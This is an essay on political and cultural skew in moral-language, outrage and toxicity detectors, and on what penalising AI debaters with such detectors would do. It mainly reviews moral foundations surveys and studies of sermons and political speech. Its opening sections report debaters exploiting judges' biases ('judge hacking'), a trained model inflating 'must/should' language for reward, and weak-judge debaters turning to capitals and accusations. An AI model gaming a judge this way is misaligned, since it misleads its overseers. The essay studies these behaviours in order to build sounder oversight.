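# Political and cultural skew in moral-language and toxicity detectors, and what it means for rewarding AI debaters

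## What a moral-language penalty is and how it could be skewed

AI debate is a way of training or overseeing AI systems in which two of them argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* for questions that are too hard for a person to answer, or even to check, without help. Both debaters see the question, state an answer, and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum (what one debater wins, the other loses), and over many rounds of training each debater learns to do whatever wins. In one of the paper's examples, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes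 only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport problem, because Alice has an incentive to raise it. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie in such a game, which Irving and colleagues leave to experiment.

The reward goes to whoever convinces the judge, though, and a debater can do that without being right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) warn in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that advanced systems may learn to exploit people's prior beliefs, intuitions and biases, which researchers call judge hacking. Irving and colleagues had the same worry when they proposed the method. They hoped that debaters would win by uncovering subtle arguments and not by "misleading salesmanship", but they also described a judge who still believes a debater's one emotionally convincing point after the opponent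 has shown that the debater's other point was misleading. They also asked whether debate could talk people out of moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with.

### Why anyone would penalize moral language

Moralized language is an obvious candidate for a penalty because it may sway a judge without giving the judge any evidence. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) summarizes research on moral persuasion which found that reasons without emotional resonance often fail to change moral positions, since intuition and feeling drive so much of moral judgment. Language models can make arguments more emotional. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), models rewrote arguments using imagery, storytelling, loaded words or vivid language. Annotators rated the rewrites as more emotionally appealing than the originals in 30 of 32 combinations of model and technique, and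 the emotional framing made people worse at detecting fallacies. Models also moralize without special encouragement. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes an analysis by Carrasco-Farre in which Claude 3 Opus used more moral language than people did when writing persuasive arguments.

Training on a judge's approval can push further in the same direction. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model compared its own arguments in pairs, and the preferred ones earned more reward. The arguments did not answer each other, so this was not a debate. Between the first and second pass through the dilemmas, the use of words such as "must" and "should" rose by about one standard deviation, and the reward favored those words more than any other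 style feature the researchers measured. Only about a quarter of the rise remained after they adjusted for longer answers. Meanwhile, the model's accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

None of this proves that moralized sentences win debates by their tone, since a passionate argument may also be a better argument. Separating the two requires changing the emotion while keeping the meaning the same. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) does this with English and German arguments, and finds that language models used as judges broadly mirrored the human pattern but missed nuances in individual judgments. The case for a penalty is therefore a reasonable suspicion with some evidence behind it.

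A moral-language penalty would act on that suspicion by subtracting from a debater's reward for each passage that a detector flags as moralized, outraged or toxic. No published debate system appears to do this. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, rewarded debaters according to the judge's confidence in their side and included no term for the language they used. Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters, so they had no reward to subtract from. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, penalized other faults in debates about solutions to mathematics problems. Debaters lost reward in proportion to the words they wrote over a limit, and a response in an invalid format received a flat −1. When the judge was especially weak, debaters began using bold type,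 capitals and accusations against the opponent, which no term in the reward addressed.

The idea fits within the theory of debate. In the formal model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), the designer chooses the debaters' incentives as well as the rules of argument. Kovařík and Carey list manipulation among the failures for which a designer could add a specific countermeasure. One of their suggestions is a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, though they concede that this may be harder to judge than the original question.

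The closest working relative comes from a different task, that of cleaning up arguments people have written online. Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, trained a model to rewrite such arguments with a reward of the form

r = α · similarity + (1 − α) · appropriateness

where α sets how much keeping the original content counts against making the text more appropriate. A classifier supplies the appropriateness score. Among the faults it looks for are "toxic emotions", meaning deceptive or excessive emotional appeals, as well as a lack of openness to the other side and unclear reasoning. In one example the model takes a heated contribution to a discussion of abortion, lowers the emotion and adds a more open ending. People who compared the rewrites preferred the more appropriate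 ones even when less of the original meaning survived. That is encouraging for an editor and a little worrying for a debate, where the lost meaning might have been the argument. A later system, by Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, uses the same kind of classifier but rewards small edits that a person can accept or reject one at a time. Neither system has an opponent or a verdict to win.

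### Moral language, outrage and toxicity

The proposal treats three properties as one, though they can easily occur separately, for example in a debate on whether a city should fine people for sleeping in its parks.

Moral language presents something as right or wrong, whatever the tone. "The fine is unfair, because people with no home cannot avoid the offense" is a calm moral argument. Moral outrage is anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, joined with blame or a wish to punish, as in "This fine is sickening cruelty, and every councillor who voted for it should pay." The definition follows *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, in which Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues counted a post as outraged only if it had the perceived violation, the emotion and the blame. Toxicity is rudeness or disrespect in a comment, and researchers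 usually define it as whatever is likely to make people leave a discussion. "You can't even read a budget table, you moron" is toxic but makes no moral claim.

Outrage is also more specific than negative sentiment. When Brady and colleagues ran their outrage detector and a negative-sentiment detector on the same 26,000 tweets, the results correlated only weakly (0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking).

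What a penalty discourages depends on which property the detector targets. A toxicity penalty doesn't affect polite arguments, even manipulative ones. An outrage penalty discourages expressions of anger and blame, some of which may be deserved. A moral-language penalty discourages the content of the argument itself. If the question is whether a fine is just, a debater can hardly answer without calling something fair or unfair, so the penalty also discourages answering the question.

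Moral language also comes in kinds. Moral foundations theory, a theory in psychology, distinguishes five sorts of moral concern, and the debate about the park can supply an argument from each:

- Care: people who have nowhere else to go will suffer in the cold.
- Fairness: the city should not punish some people for a nap that it allows to others.
- Loyalty: many of the people in the park are veterans, and a city does not abandon its own.
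- Authority: when the police ignore a law in plain sight, respect for all laws declines.
- Sanctity (or purity): the park holds a war memorial, and the camp defiles it.

Psychologists call care and fairness the individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity the binding foundations, because they hold groups together. The foundations do not correspond to sides in a debate. The loyalty argument above opposes the fine, the authority argument supports it, and a supporter could also appeal to care for the children who use the park. But the foundations are loosely associated with politics. Across the four studies in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009), American liberals endorsed and used care and fairness more than the other three, while conservatives drew on all five more equally. A detector that covers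 the foundations unevenly could therefore lean politically even if nobody intended it to.

### How a detector turns a passage into a flag

A detector is any automatic method that scores text for a property such as moral language, outrage or toxicity. The simplest is a word list. Researchers collect words that tend to signal a moral concern, such as "suffer" for care or "betray" for loyalty, and a program calculates what share of a passage's words are on the list. "The city betrayed its veterans" has five words, so if "betrayed" is the only match, the score is 0.2. The method takes little computation and anyone can inspect it, but it ignores context. "Fair" counts the same in "a fair estimate" as in "a fair trial", and "they have nowhere to go in January" may score zero although its moral point is plain.

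A trained classifier is a model adjusted until its outputs match, as closely as possible, the labels that annotators gave to a large number of passages. Given a new passage, it typically returns a number between 0 and 1, roughly its estimate of the chance that an annotator would have applied the label. The Digital Outrage Classifier, built by Brady and colleagues, is one example. It was trained on 26,000 tweets from five public controversies between 2017 and 2019, including the confirmation hearings of the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh and the forcible removal of a passenger from a United Airlines plane. Such a classifier can use context that a word list ignores, but it also reproduces its annotators' idea of outrage, learned from tweets that do not look much like an AI debater's paragraphs.

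With a prompted language model, nobody needs to label training examples. The designer gives a general-purpose model a written definition and the passage, and asks for a yes-or-no answer or a rating, say from 0 to 10. The wording of the definition now determines much of what annotators' judgments used to determine. Where that wording is vague, as with "excessive" emotion, the answer depends on associations the model learned in its own training, which are harder to inspect than a list of words.

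Whatever the type of detector, the designer sets a threshold, and a passage is flagged when its score passes that threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the moral language but also flags more text that contains none. The designer must also decide what counts as a passage. If every sentence is a passage, a debater who writes ten short moral sentences can get ten flags, while a debater who writes one long moral sentence gets one.

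### The penalty as a formula

In its simplest form the penalty gives a debater the reward

R = W − λF

where W is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, F is the number of flags and λ (lambda) is the cost of each. The length penalty of De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues has the same shape: a score for the argument, minus a weight times a measure of something unwanted.

The formula implies which passages a debater will learn to write. If a passage raises the chance of winning by Δ and the detector flags it with probability q, including it adds Δ to the expected reward and subtracts λq, so the debater gains only if Δ is greater than λq. Two debaters with equally persuasive passages could therefore have different incentives to include them, because the detector flags one debater's style more often. The rule doesn't depend on whether a passage is manipulative, so a debater can lose the full λ for a sober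 moral reason that the detector flags and nothing for a moralized appeal that it misses, however strongly that appeal sways the judge.

Subtracting flags also means the debate is no longer zero-sum. In an ordinary debate with one winner and one loser, the two rewards add up to 1. Under the penalty, they add up to 1 minus λ times the total number of flags, so the debaters share an interest in toning down their language. A designer could keep the total fixed by subtracting λ from a debater's reward for each of its own flags and adding λ for each of its opponent's. Any unevenness in the detector would then count twice in the gap between the two rewards, because each flag would lower one debater's reward and raise the other's.

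### Three ways the flags could fall unevenly

To ask whether the penalty favors a political or cultural style, let g stand for a group of texts that share one. It might be arguments in a conservative moral vocabulary, or arguments in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that mainly Black Americans speak. An AI debater has no party and no ethnicity, but its text can resemble one group's writing more than another's. The share of passages from group g that a detector should be expected to flag is

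flag rate = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR

where every term is specific to g. The base rate p is the share of the group's passages that really have the property. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of passages with the property that the detector misses. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of passages without the property that it flags anyway. So p(1 − FNR) counts the correct flags and (1 − p)FPR the mistaken ones. A debater who writes n passages in the style of group g should expect n times the flag rate in flags, and λ times that in lost reward.

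Flag rates can differ, to begin with, because base rates do. If the detector makes errors at the same rates on two groups, a and b, the gap between their flag rates is

(p of a − p of b) × (1 − FNR − FPR)

A perfect detector reproduces the whole difference in base rates, and a less accurate one reproduces less of it. Improving accuracy therefore does not remove this kind of skew and can widen it.

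Two kinds of study bear on base rates. Surveys ask people which moral concerns matter to them, which is informative about their values but only indirectly about how they write. Counts of moral language in speeches, sermons and social media posts come closer. Most such counts, however, use a detector, so what they measure is the flag rate and not p. One can recover p only by knowing the errors:

p = (flag rate − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

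In the data behind the argument-rewriting system, human annotators marked 1,182 of 2,191 arguments (54%) as inappropriate. When Ziegenbein and colleagues applied their classifier to 49,417 further arguments from the same sorts of forum, it marked 72%. The new arguments may have been worse, or the classifier may have flagged too many, and we can't tell which from the two percentages alone. Human labels avoid classifier error, but comparisons between groups can still mislead. In the tweets that Brady and colleagues had annotated, outrage appeared in 52.6% of those by liberal users and 23% of those by conservative users. But the liberals were reacting to a ban on transgender people in the military, and the conservatives to an actor whom police accused of staging a hate crime. That difference in topic could produce the gap even if neither side generally expresses outrage more readily.

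Error rates can also differ between groups that use equally much moral language. With the same base rate p for both, the gap in flag rates becomes

p × (FNR of b − FNR of a) + (1 − p) × (FPR of a − FPR of b)

When the property is rare, p is small and false positives dominate. Nearly all the text is harmless, so flagging one group's harmless text even slightly more often adds up. This is the classic way a detector treats a dialect unfairly, by flagging its ordinary words as hostile. An overall accuracy figure can't reveal the problem, because a detector can do well on average but badly on a group that makes up little of the test. The relevant evidence comes from accuracy tests that report errors separately by group, and from audits of toxicity classifiers on dialects, mentions of identity groups and other languages.

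Skew is hardest to see when it lies in the definition of moral language, which may count one side's moral concerns and leave out the other's. Suppose a detector's makers define moral language as talk of harm and injustice. The detector flags "the fine is cruel to people with nowhere to go" but not "the camp defiles a war memorial". Both results are correct under that definition, which doesn't count the memorial argument as moral language. The makers could test the detector against labels from annotators who used the same definition and find low, equal error rates for both sides. The skew would instead appear in p, where it looks like a real difference in how the two sides talk.

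Because a flag reduces a debater's reward, a definition of moral language that omits one side's concerns favors that side. In most discussions of bias, by contrast, being left out of a definition is a disadvantage. A definition that covers only the individualizing foundations would penalize debaters who rely on care and fairness, while one that treated appeals to purity or obedience as the mark of moralizing would penalize debaters who rely on the binding foundations.

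Evidence about a definition has to come from outside that definition. Surveys show which concerns different groups regard as moral. Labeling experiments vary the annotators or the instructions while keeping the text the same, which shows how much the labels depend on each. A swap test more directly probes the definition by putting the same argument into two moral vocabularies or dialects and comparing the detector's scores. For example, one version might say that a fine harms people who have nowhere to sleep, and the other that it dishonors people who served their country. Both versions oppose the same fine, so a difference in scores cannot come from the topic or the position. It can still come from either the definition or the error rates, and finding out which requires checking whether the definition, as written, covers both versions.

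## Surveys of moral values across parties and cultures

Most of the evidence that liberals and conservatives moralize about different things comes from questionnaires. Haidt and Graham (2007), in *When morality opposes justice*, proposed as a first approximation that justice makes up half of the moral world for liberals, who rely on two foundations, and a fifth of it for conservatives, who rely on all five. They also thought that liberals fail to recognize many conservative concerns as moral, and a detector's definition of moral language could leave out the same concerns.

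How much an uneven detector would disadvantage one side depends on how much the two sides' moral values differ, and the measured difference depends a good deal on how researchers ask about those values.

### What American liberals and conservatives endorse

Haidt, Graham and Brian Nosek tested the idea in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, which includes three surveys. In one, 1,613 adults on the research website Project Implicit rated how relevant 15 considerations were to their judgments of right and wrong. One fairness item was whether someone was denied their rights. The researchers left out topics such as gun rights so that people wouldn't just answer as partisans. They also included an item about whether someone believed in astrology, and dropped the 65 people who rated it highly.

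Conservatives rated care and fairness as less relevant than liberals did, and loyalty, authority and purity as more relevant. After controlling for age, gender, education and income, a difference of one standard deviation in political identity predicted an average difference of 0.25 standard deviations across the five foundations, so liberals' and conservatives' ratings overlapped a great deal. The pattern was similar among Americans, Britons and respondents from elsewhere, though the sample had 902 liberals and only 264 conservatives.

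A survey of 2,212 people in the United States repeated the relevance ratings and also asked people to agree or disagree with concrete statements, for example that chastity is still an important virtue for teenagers. Another survey asked 8,193 volunteers, most of them American, how much money it would take to get them to do unpleasant things, such as kicking a dog in the head (care) or renouncing their citizenship (loyalty). They could choose an amount from zero to a million dollars, or say they would never do it. The table gives the coefficients for political identity, which are negative where liberals scored higher and positive where conservatives did.

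| Foundation | Relevance ratings | Agreement with statements | Unwillingness to violate for money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.27 | −0.32 | 0.06 |
| Fairness | −0.36 | −0.43 | 0.07 |
| Loyalty | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Authority | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Purity | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

The gap in people's actual answers on loyalty would be smaller than the 0.67 suggests. Answers to the loyalty statements were not very consistent with one another (a reliability of 0.24, where researchers usually want at least 0.70), and the statistical model corrects for that noise when it estimates the link to an underlying trait.

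Conservatives scored higher on the binding foundations in all three columns. The liberal lead on care and fairness is less dependable. It disappears in the money survey, where conservatives were very slightly more reluctant than liberals once the researchers accounted for religious attendance and other differences. So, as far as values are a guide, the case that a detector aimed at loyalty, authority and purity would disadvantage conservatives more is stronger than the case that a detector aimed at care and fairness would disadvantage liberals more.

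Graham, Haidt and Nosek also note that if they had asked only about care and fairness, liberals would have seemed to have more moral concerns than conservatives. Much of moral psychology had done roughly that, following Elliot Turiel's definition, which confined morality to justice, rights and welfare. Counting moral language with a detector built on that definition would likely create the same false impression.

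### Two kinds of fairness, and 19 countries

The original questionnaire treats fairness as a single concern. But in the debate about sleeping in the park, one person might say that everyone has the same right to a bench, and another that the people who pay for the park have earned the use of it. Both arguments appeal to fairness, though they sound politically different.

*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) replaced fairness with two foundations, equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match merit or contribution). It did so because critics had complained that moral foundations theory ignored equality, and earlier research had found that people's beliefs about the two were separable. A person can want hard work to be rewarded and also want less inequality, so a low score on one does not imply a high score on the other. WEIRD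 stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, which describes most of the people psychologists study.

The old questionnaire had also worked poorly across cultures. In *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures*, Doğruyol and colleagues (2019) found the same five concerns in 30 societies, but individual questions reflected their foundations more strongly in some cultures than in others. Atari and colleagues cite another team that tested the short version in 27 countries and concluded that researchers could not meaningfully compare the scores. So Atari and colleagues started over with 116 new items and cut them to 36, six for each of six foundations. Respondents rate how well each item describes them from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well).

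The main sample had 3,902 people, about 205 from each of 19 countries: Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru, Belgium, France, Ireland, Switzerland, Russia, Egypt, Morocco, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Japan and New Zealand. Americans took part in the smaller studies before and after it. The researchers balanced the national samples by age, gender and political orientation, but everyone in them had enough education to complete an online survey. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) quotes the researchers acknowledging this limitation.

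The split between equality and proportionality held up across the 19 countries. The correlation between them averaged only 0.21, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. With the other foundations held constant, each extra point on equality went with a position 0.57 points further left on a ten-point political scale, and each extra point on proportionality with a position 0.30 points further right. Higher scores on care also went with positions further left (0.25), while higher scores on authority (0.55), loyalty (0.24) and purity (0.13) went with positions further right.

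UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* describes proportionality as a bridge between left and right, because both value it. Endorsement of equality rose somewhat toward both political extremes, rather than changing steadily from left to right. But a word list that includes "equal" and "rights" and omits "earned" and "deserve" would mainly detect the left's way of talking about fairness, and its makers could still honestly report that it covers the fairness foundation.

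Purity varied most between countries, with averages from 2.51 in Ireland to 4.19 in Egypt. Part of that gap may come from how people use rating scales, since Egyptians averaged above 4 on five of the six foundations and the Japanese had the lowest average on five of the six. Comparing foundations within a country partly avoids this problem, and a large difference remains. The Irish rated care 1.5 points above purity, while Egyptians rated it only about 0.2 points above. Purity also varied by religion, averaging 3.94 among Muslims, 3.21 among Christians and 2.45 among people with no religion. Atari and colleagues urge caution with all of these purity comparisons because purity was the only foundation whose questions failed their test of comparability across countries.

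They give less evidence on whether the foundations divide left from right in the same way everywhere. Their model lets each country have its own average position on the political scale but estimates a single slope for all 19, so it can't show whether purity separates left from right in Kenya as it does in France. They also examined which foundations rise and fall together from person to person. In 262,629 American responses to the old questionnaire, care and fairness formed one cluster, nearly separate from a second cluster of loyalty, authority and purity. In 16 of the 19 countries, all six foundations formed a single cluster. Of the other three, Ireland and New Zealand came closest to the American pattern, with care and equality in one cluster and the remaining four foundations in another, while in Peru equality paired with purity.

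The individualizing and binding labels may therefore describe Americans better than they describe most people. A designer who checks a detector only for balance between American liberals and conservatives could miss a larger skew by country or religion. If people's writing reflects the values they report in questionnaires, a detector that treats talk of purity as moralizing would reduce the reward more for a style common in Egypt or Nigeria than for one common in Ireland.

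### Comparing specific wrongs

Asking people which principles matter to them invites them to describe the sort of person they think they are. In February 2022 the polling company YouGov instead asked 1,598 people in the United Kingdom and 2,375 in the United States to compare specific acts. Each respondent saw six pairs of short descriptions of bad behavior and picked the worse one in each pair, or said they were about the same. One pair compared a man who lied about how many days he had taken off work with a man who punished his dog by leaving it out in the rain. Each of the 74 descriptions showed a violation of one moral foundation, and none was overtly political.

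The analysis assumes that every violation has a severity, α, and that the choices depend on the difference:

log-odds that A is judged worse than B = α of A − α of B

with an adjustment for ties. Researchers can estimate the severities separately for the left and the right and see how well they match. They matched very well. The correlation was 0.94 in the United Kingdom and 0.91 in the United States, and even between strongly liberal and strongly conservative Americans it was 0.82.

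In April 2023 YouGov gave 2,321 Americans pairs of items from the old moral foundations questionnaire and asked which they agreed with more, or which was more relevant to their moral thinking. This time the correlation between left and right was 0.37. Between the two extremes it was 0.05, though the true figure could be anywhere from −0.43 to 0.54. People chose between pairs in both experiments, so the format can't explain why abstract principles divided them while particular wrongs mostly did not.

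The correlation of 0.91 somewhat overstates the agreement. The violations differed far more in severity than the questionnaire items differed in importance, and a wider range raises a correlation even when disagreements stay the same size. But the political gaps also shrank for every foundation except loyalty, and they nearly vanished for fairness and sanctity. A more serious limitation for AI debate is that the descriptions deliberately avoided politics, which makes sense in a study of moral intuition but won't be possible in a debate about abortion or policing.

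### Whose authority, and whose rights

People answering a questionnaire also have to imagine whom a principle protects. Someone asked about respect for authority may picture a police officer or an environmental regulator, and their answer may depend on which. In *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values Depends*, Voelkel and Brandt (2018) ran two preregistered experiments with a total of 958 Americans to find out how much of the moral divide is a preference for one's own side.

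In the first experiment, 542 people each answered one of four versions of the old questionnaire. One version had the original wording, and the others named liberals, conservatives or middle-class people in every item. For example, "Justice is the most important requirement for a society" became a statement about justice for liberals. The table shows how much endorsement, rated from 0 to 5, changed with each step from liberal to conservative on a seven-point scale of political identity.

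| Foundation | About liberals | About middle-class people | About conservatives | Original wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.04* | −0.10 |
| Loyalty | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Authority | −0.06* | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Sanctity | 0.05* | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

(An asterisk marks a slope that is not reliably different from zero. For care, the slope did not differ reliably between versions and was −0.06 overall.)

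A slope of 0.32 adds up to nearly two points between someone very liberal and someone very conservative, so these effects are not small. When the authorities in question were liberals, the conservative lead on authority disappeared. The difference on loyalty reversed. But taking sides doesn't explain the whole divide, because conservatives still scored higher on all three binding foundations, and liberals on fairness, when the items were about middle-class people.

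Voelkel and Brandt admit that some of the rewritten items were odd. A question about loyalty to liberals may just measure whether someone likes liberals. In their second experiment, which used more natural material, 416 people rated how wrong various acts were, such as a student calling her professor a fool. The professor was described as liberal, as conservative or with no political label. The loyalty slope for liberal targets was now close to zero (0.04) rather than negative, so the wording may have contributed to the earlier reversal. Responses on care now depended on the victim's politics, with liberals more disturbed than conservatives by emotional harm to liberals (−0.08) and less disturbed by emotional harm to conservatives (0.16).

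Voelkel and Brandt conclude that people have different values and also look after their own group, and that they adjust what they endorse when the two conflict. This combined explanation fits the data better than either one alone.

The second experiment also complicates the YouGov results. It drew on the same collection of specific, mostly nonpolitical violations, and conservatives still judged breaches of loyalty (0.26), authority (0.16) and sanctity (0.23) more harshly when no group was named. Concrete examples alone therefore don't eliminate the gap. Voelkel and Brandt's respondents rated each act separately, so they could condemn every act severely, while YouGov's had to choose the worse of two. Voelkel and Brandt also recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, while YouGov weighted its samples to match the population. Either difference could explain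 the conflicting results.

A swap test of moral vocabulary should keep the target group the same. Changing "the fine harms people with nowhere to sleep" to "the fine dishonors people who served their country" also changes the group from homeless people to veterans. "The fine harms homeless veterans" and "the fine dishonors homeless veterans" make a better pair, because any difference in a detector's scores can't be due to a change of group.

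### From endorsing a value to arguing with it

The YouGov experiments seriously challenge the older surveys as measures of people's moral intuitions. They are less of a challenge here because a detector processes arguments rather than intuitions, and arguments are full of the abstract principles on which left and right diverged. Graham, Haidt and Nosek described their relevance ratings as people's theories about their own moral judgment, and expected those theories to agree with the reasons people give in moral arguments. Two people might agree about how bad it is to insult a professor and still defend their verdicts in different words, one talking about respect and the other about hurt feelings.

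That is still only an expectation about arguments, and none of these surveys recorded arguments. People don't always argue from their own values. Research on moral reframing, which Voelkel and Brandt discuss, suggests that arguments from the binding foundations may persuade conservatives more than liberals, so a liberal who wants to persuade a conservative has reason to use the vocabulary of loyalty or sanctity. An AI debater has even more reason to adapt its vocabulary, because training rewards whatever persuades the judge and it gains nothing from being faithful to a party's values.

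A rating also can't be converted into a base rate. An average of 4 out of 5 for care doesn't tell us whether care language appears in a tenth of someone's sentences or in half of them. People might even say little about a value they strongly endorse, since they seldom spell out what they assume their listeners already accept. To estimate p, the share of passages that contain moral language, researchers have to look at what people say or write, as Graham, Haidt and Nosek did in their fourth study by counting words in sermons.

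## Moral language in speeches, sermons and social media posts

Graham, Haidt and Nosek first tried counting moral words in the speeches of Republican and Democratic candidates at party conventions. They gave up because the speeches contained so many policy proposals and appeals to the political center that counting words didn't reveal what was morally distinctive about either side. Sermons suited them better because ministers generally write their own, often about how to live, for a congregation that shares a moral outlook.

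### Sermons

The fourth study in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* compares 69 sermons from Unitarian Universalist churches, which are politically liberal, with 34 from Southern Baptist churches, which are conservative. The sermons total about 314,000 words. Before reading any sermons, the researchers compiled a dictionary of 295 words and word stems, some for upholding a moral foundation ("kindness", "obey") and some for violating it ("hurt", "betray"). They left out words such as "just", which more often means "only" than "fair".

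They then took the 23 words and stems that differed most in frequency between the churches and copied out all 3,281 passages containing them. Raters who didn't know which church a passage came from scored it 1 for supporting the foundation, −1 for rejecting it and 0 if the usage was unclear or irrelevant.

| Foundation | Share of words, Unitarian | Share of words, Baptist | Average rating in context, Unitarian | Average rating in context, Baptist |
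|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.44% | 0.26% | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Fairness | 0.22% | 0.10% | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Loyalty | 0.52% | 0.22% | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Authority | 0.46% | 0.98% | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Purity | 0.25% | 0.64% | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The raw counts fit the theory for every foundation except loyalty, whose words were more than twice as common in the liberal sermons. In context, though, Unitarians often used words like "group" and "individual" to argue for independence from the group, and the ratings put the Baptists ahead on loyalty after all. (The negative care rating for Baptists is less informative than it looks. It comes from only two stems, "violen-" and "war", and the Baptists' wars were mostly between heaven and hell.)

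A penalty based on a word list, however, would depend on the raw counts. If a Unitarian preacher warns people against letting some authority tell them what to believe, the list counts the word "authority" just as it would in a call for obedience. Reading the passages in context resolves the apparent conflict with the theory about values, but the penalty would still reduce the preacher's reward.

The direction of the skew also depends on which foundations the word list covers. Care and fairness words make up 0.66% of the Unitarian (liberal) sermons and 0.36% of the Baptist (conservative) ones, so a list limited to those two foundations would match the liberal sermons nearly twice as often. A list of loyalty, authority and purity words would match 1.23% of the liberal text and 1.84% of the conservative text. With all five foundations, the totals are about 1.9% and 2.2%. That difference is fairly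 small, and a penalty on matches would fall slightly more heavily on the conservatives.

I would not expect even these figures to carry over to secular argument unchanged.

 

These two denominations were unusually political, and some of the listed words have religious uses that would not come up in a city council debate. For example, "father" is on the authority list, but Baptists also use it to refer to God.

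### Politicians and the public

Results from secular politics were more mixed. Haidt (2012), in *Which party owns which words*, looked up single words in the Congressional Record since 1996. Democrats more often used "compassion" and "equality", and Republicans "sanctity" and "purity", as the theory predicts. But Democrats also used "loyalty" and "patriotism" slightly more often. For authority, Haidt first used the word "respect", which Democrats said more often. After a reader objected that liberals often call for respect for the dignity of individuals, Haidt tried "obedience", which Republicans said more often. "Obedience" is probably the better measure, but switching to it reversed which party seemed to care more about authority.

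Frimer followed up the sermon study in 2020 with two replications and six extensions. The political texts included State of the Union addresses, floor speeches and party platforms. *Moral-Language Use by U.S. Political Elites* (Wang and Inbar, 2020) reports that the association between ideology and moral language in these texts was inconsistent and depended on the dictionary. *Speaking Different Languages or Reading from the Same Script* (2016) likewise reports little reliable evidence that Democratic and Republican politicians differ in value-related language. By contrast, *From Barack Obama to Donald Trump*, a study of convention speeches from 2008 to 2020, found that Republicans appealed more to authority, and in 2020 to purity, while Democrats appealed mostly to harm.

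Some of the disagreement comes from the topic. Wang and Inbar describe an analysis of Senate debates on abortion from 1989 to 2006 in which Republicans used more purity and fairness language than Democrats. In newspaper opinion articles about stem-cell research, supporters wrote more about harm, and only opponents used purity language.

The speaker's role seems to matter too. In *Moral Discourse in the Twitterverse*, Sterling and Jost (2017) analyzed 11 million tweets from nearly 25,000 US residents. Liberals expressed more concern about fairness, and conservatives about loyalty, authority and purity, roughly as the questionnaires would predict. Liberals also used more harm language than conservatives among the less politically sophisticated, but conservatives used more among the most sophisticated.

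Sterling and Jost then examined 59,000 tweets from 388 members of Congress. Liberal legislators used more fairness and harm words and, unexpectedly, more loyalty and purity words. Conservative legislators used more authority words. Follow-up analyses suggested that both sides used similar words to promote different policies. An AI debater that argues like an ordinary conservative on Twitter might therefore be flagged for purity language more often than its liberal opponent, while one that argues like a conservative legislator might be flagged less often.

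### Losing power

Wang and Inbar suspected that studies of politicians disagreed partly because they covered different years. A party out of power has reasons to moralize. It needs to mobilize supporters, and members of a threatened group tend to defend their identity, sometimes by treating their own values as sacred and their opponents as wicked. If this is right, the amount of moral language each party uses in a single year partly reflects which party is out of power.

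They also wanted a better method than counting words, since most tweets contain no word from a moral dictionary and so score zero. They used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words in such a way that words with similar meanings, like "car" and "automobile", have similar numbers. For each foundation they used four seed words about upholding it (virtue) and four about violating it (vice). The virtue words for authority were "authority", "obey", "respect" and "tradition", and the vice words were "subversion", "disobey", "disrespect" and "chaos". The average of a category's four vectors is a single vector d, and the average of the vectors for the words in a tweet is a vector t. The tweet's score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

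similarity = (t · d) / (|t| × |d|)

Scores can range from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match in meaning. A tweet that calls someone a turncoat can score high on loyalty vice even though "turncoat" isn't among the seed words.

Wang and Inbar first scored 687,360 tweets from 578 congressional accounts, posted between January 2016 and January 2018. Democrats scored higher than Republicans in all ten categories, even those for authority and purity. The gap ranged from 0.19 standard deviations for loyalty virtue to 0.39 for fairness vice. After Donald Trump won the November 2016 presidential election, both parties' scores rose, but the Democrats' rose more in every category except care virtue. Democratic scores rose by 0.17 to 0.45 standard deviations, while the largest Republican increase was 0.22.

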